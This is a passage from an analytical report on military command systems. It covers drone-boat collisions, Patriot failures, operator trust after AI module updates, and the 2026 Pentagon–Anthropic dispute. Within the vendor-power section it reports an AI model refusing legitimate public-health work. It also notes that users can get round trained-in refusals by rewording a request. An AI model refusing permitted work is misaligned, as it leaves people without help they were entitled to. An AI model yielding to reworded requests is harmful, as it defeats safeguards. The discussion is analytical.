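In July, during another test off California, a boat built by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix what they took to be a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported on it in August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) tentatively identified the stalled boat as a Corsair and the other as a GARC.

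The cause is less certain than in June. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that people and software were both at fault in the two accidents, and that the boats' own systems had not communicated properly with the separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. It is unclear which software was steering the BlackSea boat or why that boat did not avoid the other one.

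The collision does show a problem with the most common safety measure in robotics, which is to stop when something goes wrong. Stopping protects a boat that is alone on the water, but in a group the stopped boat becomes an obstacle, and it is safe only if the others can detect it or receive a warning. Each company can test its own boat's emergency stop thoroughly without testing how a competitor's boat responds to it.

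After the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to \$20 million with L3Harris, a software supplier, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so it may not have concluded that L3Harris caused either accident. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy office that bought the boats also came under review after a series of setbacks.

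The programme continued despite all this. Manson writes that in 2025 Replicator's leaders were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed the GARC's first such exercise.

### Future Combat Systems, 2003 to 2009

The Army's Future Combat Systems programme failed before it could cause an accident. It began because the Army's tanks were too heavy to fly quickly to a distant war, and its lighter forces were too weak to fight heavy ones. In 1999 the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, set a goal of putting a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours.

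The Army planned 18 kinds of new equipment, including armoured vehicles, drones, robots, sensors and missile launchers, all connected by one network. The new vehicles would have much less armour than a tank, so their crews would rely on the network to find the enemy first and strike from a distance. Full development started in 2003, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the end of the vehicle programme in April 2009, after the Army had spent roughly \$18 billion.

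Pernin, Axelband, Drezner and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied the failure in *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a report for the Army. Three of the problems they examined matter most for open command systems.

#### Requirements that depended on one another

The Army wrote detailed requirements for individual systems before it understood well enough how the whole brigade would fight. It wanted vehicles that weighed no more than about 20 tons, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them, but that protected their crews about as well as a tank. It could have both only if information provided much of the protection that armour usually provides.

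This made the network part of each vehicle's protection. A late or unreliable radio put the crew at risk, because the vehicle didn't have enough armour to survive a surprise attack. Roadside bombs in Iraq made the problem worse, since knowing where enemy tanks are does little to protect a vehicle from a buried bomb. Engineers added armour, which made the vehicles too heavy for the original transport plan, and the Army then had to revise other requirements.

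#### Parts that did not exist yet

Many of the technologies were immature when full development began. Some of the most important, including the radios, belonged to separate programmes with their own budgets and schedules. The integrators designed the network around radios whose size, range and capacity were still changing.

A simple calculation shows why this is risky. If each of 18 systems has a 90% chance of being ready on time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all of them are ready together is

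$$0.9^{18} \approx 0.15$$

A delay in a shared radio would affect many systems at once, so the systems' delays would not be independent. This dependence could raise the chance that everything is on time, but one late part could also hold up most of the brigade.

#### An integrator that the Army could not easily check

The Army hired Boeing, working with SAIC, as its "lead systems integrator". The two companies helped define the system, and chose and managed the subcontractors. The Army did not have enough engineers of its own to integrate so many systems, which also made it hard to judge the integrator's work independently. Gates also complained that the contract's fees gave the government little leverage over costs.

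The Army later tried to supply some of the sensors and robots to ordinary infantry brigades, but it never fielded the planned brigade. Congress had already restricted the use of companies as lead integrators in 2008. From October 2010, the Pentagon could give that role on a major weapon system only to a company that already had it.

Modular policy avoids part of this problem. The six-slot brigade can begin with modules that already work and replace them one at a time, so a late recogniser delays one slot rather than the whole command post. The government also owns the interfaces, which makes it easier to replace an integrator that performs badly. But the shortage of engineers is just as serious in an open system. If the Army again relies on a company to judge whether the modules work together, it may be unable to tell whether the company is right, even if it owns every interface document.

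### A failure inside a closed system

Closed systems have failed in similar ways, so open architecture is not to blame for all of this. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, listed Raytheon as Patriot's prime contractor, with Lockheed Martin making one type of interceptor. The Army therefore had a single main supplier to call on, but this did not prevent the shootdowns in 2003.

An earlier Patriot failure resembles a bad module swap even more closely. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO, Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the software kept time.

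Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. The computer multiplied that count by 0.1 to get seconds, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer had to cut the number short, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts:

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

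A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

The software predicted where a missile would be by subtracting one time from another, so the clock error would have cancelled if both times had been wrong by the same amount. Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) explains that programmers had earlier added a more accurate way of converting the time, but had not used it everywhere it was needed. One time in the subtraction came from the new method and the other from the old one, so the errors no longer cancelled.

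Improving one piece of code therefore made the combination worse, even though one contractor was responsible for the whole product. The brigade's ranking module could fail in the same way if it had adapted to the old recogniser's mistakes.

People also played a part in the failure. Israeli forces had reported about two weeks earlier that Patriot lost accuracy after running for several hours. The Army then warned units that very long run times could cause problems, but did not tell them how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

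Making one company responsible for the whole system helps only after somebody has thought to examine the connections and found the fault.

### Sorting the causes

The table uses three tests to sort the causes. A fault belongs to one part if repairing that part alone would remove it. It belongs to a join if each part works as its makers intended but the combination does not, or if the connection itself fails. It belongs to people if somebody could reasonably have acted differently with the information they had or should have had.

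| Case | Joins between parts | One part | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Weak links to headquarters and other radars | Broad criteria for classifying missiles | Training that encouraged trust in the software |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Link 16 outages, and IFF replies that did not match the shared radar picture | Radar trouble on the plane overhead | Little joint training, a poor handover and a bad decision to fire |
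| Towed drone boat, 2025 | An 80-metre rule on a boat tied to another | A safety lock that one message could disable | An accidental command |
| Drone-boat collision, 2025 | Reported breakdowns between boats and autonomy software | A boat that stalled | Human error of an unknown kind |
| Future Combat Systems | Vehicles that relied on the network for protection | Immature radios and other technology | Requirements set too early, and weak oversight |
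| Dhahran, 1991 | Two methods of converting time in one calculation | A clock that drifted | A warning that gave no time limit |

Failures of identification equipment are hard to classify because the equipment needs a working device at each end and the same codes in both. The fault may lie in a part, such as a transponder without power, or in the join, such as when two working devices have different codes. The Defense Science Board's public findings on Mode IV do not separate these two kinds of fault, so the table leaves Mode IV out of the Patriot row.

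Every case has an entry in every column, so it is misleading to name a single cause, and there was usually more than one chance to prevent the harm. A proper handover could have saved the Gettysburg's target without new software. A display that marked the IFF as faulty could also have saved it, and is probably the more reliable remedy because a tired crew can forget a handover. But engineers can't build a warning for a fault nobody knows about, and on the Gettysburg, reports of the failures were not properly passed up the chain of command.

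#### How far the comparison holds

In the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, nobody had just replaced a module behind an interface, and the systems relied mainly on rules written by programmers rather than on models that had learned from data. The shootdowns are therefore poor evidence for how often a new recogniser will make mistakes, or what kind.

They are better evidence of what happens after a system makes a mistake. In both cases a crew received a wrong or incomplete identification, had little time, and had no easy way to check it against another source. The brigade's officer would be in the same position if a new recogniser labelled a farm truck as a launcher. It would make little difference to the officer whether a written rule or a learned model produced the wrong label.

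Faults in an AI module may be harder to detect than faults in the equipment on the Gettysburg. A broken data link can trigger an alarm, and technicians can test a transponder, but a recogniser that mislabels ambulances may give no sign of the error.

The drone boats are a closer match because they ran autonomy software from a separate supplier. However, the June accident depended on an accidental command and a fixed rule about distance, not on an error by a learned model. It is therefore good evidence about the dangers of connecting a vehicle to another company's software, but much weaker evidence about AI.

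Choosing only failures also introduces bias. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during a campaign with 41,000 friendly flights, and nobody has a list of the aircraft that a good data link saved. These cases can show how linked systems fail, but not whether linking systems makes accidents more common overall.

A module swap should be easier to manage than the failures on the Gettysburg in one respect, because a brigade can usually choose when to install a new recogniser, whereas Link 16 and the IFF broke down unpredictably during combat. The brigade can make the change between operations, tell each shift what is different, and keep the old version ready. The incoming operators on the Gettysburg would have needed only a sentence about the IFF to know that the lack of an IFF reply from a returning jet was not evidence that it was hostile.

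## Do operators still understand the system after a module changes?

Operators often no longer understand the system after a module changes, and they can miss more mistakes even when the new module is more accurate. An officer who works with a recognition module for months learns where it tends to go wrong and checks those tracks more carefully. A replacement can make its errors in different places while the screen looks the same.

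### A better module, more missed errors

Suppose the brigade is guarding a coast, and the officer reviews 1,000 tracks (all numbers in this example are invented). Module A mislabels 100 of them, all in coastal clutter, the jumble of waves, rocks and small boats along the shore. The officer has learned to distrust A there and catches 90% of those errors.

The brigade then swaps in module B, which mislabels only 60 tracks. Of these, 20 are in clutter, where the officer still catches 90%. The other 40 are outside clutter, where A never made mistakes, and the officer catches only 10% of them.

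| | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in clutter | 100 | 20 |
| Caught in clutter | 90 | 18 |
| Errors elsewhere | 0 | 40 |
| Caught elsewhere | 0 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 38 |

The module's accuracy rose from 90% to 94%, but the officer missed nearly four times as many errors. The officer would have to catch 80% of the errors outside the clutter for B to do no worse than A.

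If the officer had no time to check anything, B would be better from the first day, because 60 errors would get through instead of 100. More generally, B is better immediately for any officer who was catching fewer than 55% of A's errors. The swap therefore does the most harm where officers were checking A's output well.

### The experiment behind the idea

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with what users have already learned. In their example, a doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes mistakes on elderly patients.

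The researchers tested this with an online game, which they also describe in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid workers had to decide whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also choose to compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Someone who accepted every answer would, on average, earn

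$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0 \text{ cents}$$

The correct answers were random, so nobody could become good at the task without Marvin. The only way to make money was to learn when Marvin failed, which might be on blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The compatible update raised workers' scores, but the incompatible one left them lower than if Marvin had never been updated, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

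Relearning would probably take longer in a command post than it did in this game. Marvin's errors depended on two or three visible features, but a recogniser's errors may follow no pattern that anyone can describe. The workers also found out immediately whether they had been right, while the brigade's officer may wait days for images of a strike and may never learn that a "truck" was really a launcher.

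### How often do updates introduce new errors?

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}$$

They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every model, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the updated model got wrong 60% of the cases the old model had got right. These updates were unusually large because the first models were trained on so little data.

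If module B's errors in clutter are all on tracks that A also mislabelled, B keeps 860 of A's 900 correct labels, for a score of 0.96. That is far better than any update in the study, yet nearly four times as many errors get through. An update can score high and still let more errors through if its few new errors are in places the officer doesn't check.

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of small language models, each to a newer version from the same family. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the new versions failed 25% to 29% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly, although four of the five updates raised overall accuracy.

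Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 solved about nine in ten, and its successor lost only 2.6% of them. A mature recogniser might therefore lose fewer correct answers than the MMLU-Pro results suggest.

These were all updates within one family. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines a case closer to a change of vendor, in which an independently trained search component replaces an existing one. It cites earlier research showing that search results can improve on average but get worse for individual queries. A rival vendor's recogniser may well fail on more of the cases the old module got right than a retrained version would, since nobody trained it to resemble the old module, but these studies do not compare the two.

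A new label in a module's output is another warning sign. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips in classifiers are most likely when developers add categories. If vendor A adds "decoy" to its list, for example, the updated module may label some real launchers as decoys. According to the paper, negative flips can also affect answers a model was highly confident in, so an officer who checks only the low-confidence tracks could miss them.

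### How readily do people follow a wrong label?

Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on a machine. The Army's training encouraged this habit in Patriot crews before 2003. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, while others read that both were still under way.

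People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI apparently makes people more willing to defer to it, while a lot makes them less willing. These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

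A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looks more directly at mistakes. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the easier trials, where a careful look could settle the question, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages are of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

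The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure may be misleading. It covers 516 cadet trials, roughly the number of all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it probably includes trials in which cadets had agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch.

The cadets' results are encouraging, although the researchers could not show that military training caused the difference. Neither experiment included a swap, and participants had ten rounds with an adviser whose accuracy was random, so they could not learn its weak spots. The brigade's officer, by contrast, knows module A too well.

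Research on civilian AI suggests that people can keep judging a system by its earlier behavior after it changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people may carry expectations from one task into later ones, even when the tasks differ substantially. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which an overconfident system led people to rely on it wrongly over the long term, even if its confidence later became accurate. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier research found that users often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse.

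Better modules may also make officers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the officer relaxed because of B's good record in clutter and caught only half of its errors there, 46 errors would get through instead of 38.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's rules on screens and training also cover the brigade's drone. The Department of Defense requires status feedback, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that shows which actions they must take and which the system will take.

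The swap from A to B could satisfy all three requirements with no change to the interface. The buttons would be in the same places, the status light would still be green, and the officer could still switch recognition off. None of this would help the officer find the 40 errors outside the clutter. The feedback requirement could help more if designers took "status" to include the module's version and its known weaknesses, but the directive doesn't define the word that way.

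The training rules also require the military departments to certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The departments must review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limitations are. B's errors outside the clutter are a limitation that a course on A would not cover.

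However, the directive does not tie an operator's certificate to a module version or define "periodically". An annual review could satisfy the wording even if the brigade used twelve versions of its recogniser that year.

Another clause better supports retraining after each significant swap. It requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with operator training. If the officers have trained only on A, a commander could reasonably conclude that the officers should not use B in combat yet. The clause does not state this explicitly, and a commander can act on that conclusion only if somebody reports that the module has changed.

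### Can training keep up with monthly swaps?

A brigade can probably retrain its officers if only one slot changes each month. Suppose testers collect 20 of B's new errors and mix them with 60 tracks that B labelled correctly. An officer who spends two minutes on each of the 80 tracks finishes in 160 minutes. If all six slots changed every month and needed similar lessons, each officer would need 16 hours of training a month. A brigade in combat is unlikely to spare its officers for that long.

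Preparing the lesson may be harder than teaching it. If 800 of the 1,000 tracks are outside the clutter and B mislabels 40 of those 800, its error rate there is 5%. Testers would need about 400 such tracks with known answers to find 20 errors. They would have to collect new tracks whenever the module, the terrain or the enemy's camouflage changed.

If modules changed monthly, the brigade could meet the training duties for one module with good test data, but probably not for all six. It could easily meet the interface duties however often modules changed, so meeting them is weak evidence that an officer understands the latest version.

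### Telling operators what changed

The easiest remedy is a notice, but its wording matters a great deal. A useful notice describes a specific error, such as "B often labels tractors with raised loaders as launchers". "Accuracy has improved by four percentage points" would be true of B, but dangerous if it led the officer to relax. "Check outside the clutter too" is not much better, because the officer would have to examine 1,000 tracks carefully instead of 200.

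*Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help restore their trust after failures. This helps only if the new module deserves that trust. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that their adviser was well tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. This suggests that trained officers would pay attention to a notice about testing, so a vendor that exaggerates its testing could do real damage.

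Even an accurate notice may leave the officer unable to explain the change. Hatherley (2025) calls this problem "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. Suppose A labelled a shape under netting as a launcher last week, and B labels a nearly identical shape as a truck today. The officer has to decide which label to believe, and the newer one isn't necessarily right. Hatherley considers several remedies, including explanations of the change and continually updated reports on the model, and concludes that all have significant limits or risks.

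Notices also cover only errors that testers have found. If each of six module slots were updated monthly, an officer would receive 72 notices a year and might soon stop reading them closely.

### Limiting the new errors

An army could instead require vendors to introduce fewer new errors in the first place. Bansal and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

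$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here *L* is the usual penalty for wrong answers, *D* is an extra penalty for errors on examples the old model got right, and λ<sub>c</sub> sets the weight of the extra penalty. In the paper's tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more.

A buyer can also set a firm limit on negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that keeps their rate at zero or below a chosen ceiling. In the coastal example, B could make at most eight errors outside the clutter without letting through more errors than A. That is about 0.9% of the 900 tracks that A got right, while B's actual rate is 4.4%.

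A ceiling works better for updates from one vendor than for swaps between vendors. According to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), most studies of backward compatibility train the new model with the old one as a reference. Vendor A has little reason to give its model to a competitor. If its contract with vendor A allowed it, the army could run A's model on a shared set of images and tell vendor B which ones it got right. Vendor B could then calculate the extra penalty without access to A's software.

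A strict ceiling on new errors could block a module that fixes 80 old errors but introduces nine new ones, even if the old errors were far more serious. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes tailoring updates to individual users to ease the conflict between compatibility and accuracy. This would be awkward in a command post, where officers on different shifts share a module.

Another option is to keep A running in the background after the swap and flag every track on which the two modules disagree. In the coastal example, this would flag 120 tracks, assuming the modules give the same wrong label to the 20 tracks they both get wrong. A would be wrong on 80 of the flagged tracks and B on 40. If the officer caught 90% of B's errors among the flagged tracks, six errors would get through overall, fewer than with A alone. At 15 seconds each, the flagged tracks would take half an hour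 to check. But the officer might also overrule B on some of the 80 flagged tracks it had labeled correctly.

Software is not yet good at making that choice itself. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, and accuracy clearly improved in only one of three tests. In the other two, switching back lost about as many correct answers as it recovered.

### Deciding when to retrain

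An army could require retraining whenever a new module gets wrong more than, say, 1% of the cases the old one got right. Testers can calculate this percentage before the swap, and B would exceed the limit. But the percentage does not measure whether the officer would notice the new errors.

Trainers could directly test whether an officer recognises B's errors. In an exercise, they could plant 20 of B's known errors among correctly labelled tracks and require the officer to catch at least 15. An officer who normally catches 90% of such errors would fail only about 1% of the time, while one who catches 10% would almost never pass. Twenty errors are enough to tell these two officers apart because their catch rates differ so much.

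Trainers should plant errors only in exercises, since one in live operations could lead to a real strike. Officers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so their results should be treated as an upper limit on how well they would do in combat. Even so, passing would be better evidence of understanding than a certificate from a course on the previous module.

### Keeping the old module until the new one is worth it

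A better module can be the right choice even if it causes trouble at first. Hatherley notes that people working with an updated AI eventually perform as well as before, as they learn how the new version behaves. In the coastal example, an officer who learned to catch 90% of B's errors everywhere would let six through per 1,000 tracks, compared with ten under A.

Suppose that learning takes 1,000 tracks and the officer improves steadily. About 22 errors would get through in that time, 12 more than with A. After that, B would let through four fewer errors than A per 1,000 tracks, so it would take another 3,000 tracks to make up for the extra 12. At 40 tracks a day, the swap would start to reduce total errors after 100 days. A brigade that installed a module with a new pattern of errors every month would never reach that point, but one that did so every six months would have fewer errors overall.

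This is a good reason to let a unit keep its old version until a pause in operations, when officers have time to train. But a version that fixes old errors without adding new ones needs little adjustment from officers, so the unit can install it straight away. Waiting becomes more dangerous if the enemy starts using decoys that fool the old module, or if somebody finds a security flaw in it.

Letting each unit choose when to swap modules could leave units running different versions. Hatherley describes a doctor who gets different diagnoses for matching patients at two hospitals because each hospital has updated the same AI separately. An officer who transferred between brigades could likewise expect the module to behave as it did in the old brigade, and a headquarters above both might receive two labels for the same truck. Commanders could reduce the confusion by agreeing on a date for each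 swap and showing the module's version beside every label. Even with a choice, a brigade can keep module A only as long as vendor A allows it to run.

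## Who controls a module whose vendor can limit, change or withdraw it?

The army and the vendor share control of such a module, and a swap can shift the balance between them even when the interface stays the same. The vendor can limit the army's use of the module by contract and train the module to refuse certain requests. It can also change the module or cut it off if the module runs on the vendor's computers or the army needs the vendor for new versions. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over the vendor's power to limit, change and withdraw its models.

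### Same interface, different limits

Suppose the brigade replaces text assistant A with assistant B. Each takes a typed request and returns text.

| Source of vendor power | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | No use in selecting targets without an officer | Any lawful use |
| Trained-in refusals | Usually declines to draft a strike order that names no approving officer | Drafts the order |
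| Updates and cut-off | Runs on the brigade's server, out of the vendor's reach | Runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can change it overnight |

Both assistants pass the conformance test because a refusal also counts as text. But the swap removes two limits on the brigade and lets a vendor shut the assistant off, which it couldn't do before.

Testers could measure the change in refusals by sending each assistant 500 requests that it should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Suppose assistant A refuses 450 of the improper requests and 20 of the proper ones, while assistant B refuses 50 of the improper requests and 2 of the proper ones. B then complies with 450 improper requests, compared with 50 for A. Staff officers will probably still prefer B, because they rarely make improper requests and they remember the proper ones that A refused.

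A trained-in refusal works at the moment of the request, even if nobody is watching. But the model can't check who is asking or whether a lawyer has approved the plan, and a user can sometimes get round the refusal by rewording the request. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

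### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

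In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise military systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

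Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally made two designations, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

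Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the main justification, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

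### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the law targets covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms isn't a saboteur. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

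Her ruling is also the best public record of what Anthropic could do to a model in service. Once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed Claude Gov, the company could not alter it, shut it down, see the prompts or enforce its usage terms by technical means. The government offered no evidence against this. In mid-March Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later the government was instead citing the risk of a "poisoned" update.

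That argument was more successful in Washington, where the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law behind the designation covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch, the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

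The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. They do disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

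The majority was right that control over a model's next version gives a vendor power, but every vendor of a trained model has that control. At the May hearing, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Yet in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model therefore removed Anthropic's restrictions on use but gave the new vendor the same power over future versions.

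Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" to require deliberate deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The effect may spread beyond companies that make AI. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised defence contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

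On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public as of early December, so the designation under the 2018 law stands.

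### Replacing Claude in Maven

The dispute forced the Pentagon to carry out a large, real swap. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) confirms that Claude was built into Palantir's Maven Smart System, though exactly what Claude did there is less well documented.

In early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on those systems had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.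 In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

If "months ago" means July or earlier, the Maven swap took at most about five months from the March order. The remaining 10% of the work was still unfinished when the 180 days ended in early September, although a preliminary injunction had suspended some of the March measures by then. The Pentagon kept using the product for months after calling it an unacceptable risk, because it needed time for what Hegseth called a "seamless transition".

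Civilian agencies moved faster and with less preparation, and several cut off Claude within days of Trump's order. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department instructed staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work an organisation should do before it loses a module.

It is unclear how much open interfaces helped with Maven, because no detailed public account describes what engineers rebuilt or retested. Language models are probably among the easier modules to swap, since most accept and return text. Engineers may still have to rewrite instructions tuned to Claude, reconnect any tools it used, and repeat their tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested each new Claude version before approving it, so they had a process to start from. But the Pentagon's manual on operational tests excludes generative AI, so it gave testers no standard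 procedure for comparing the old model with the new ones.

As evidence that the swap went well, Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster". Those are real advantages, but users may also like an assistant because it refuses less often or sounds more certain. Both men also had a stake in the result, since Michael had written the case against Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. Error rates from before and after the change would make a claim of no operational impact more convincing, because officers can miss more mistakes after a swap without noticing any difference, as in the coastal example.

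Still, the episode is strong evidence for having several vendors. Michael said relying on one model would be a mistake even without a dispute, because the leading model changes so often. If the Pentagon had been unable to replace Claude, it would have had to accept Anthropic's terms, compel the company to supply the model, or do without it.

### What NSPM-11 does to vendor power

Three months after the designation, Trump signed NSPM-11, ordering national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

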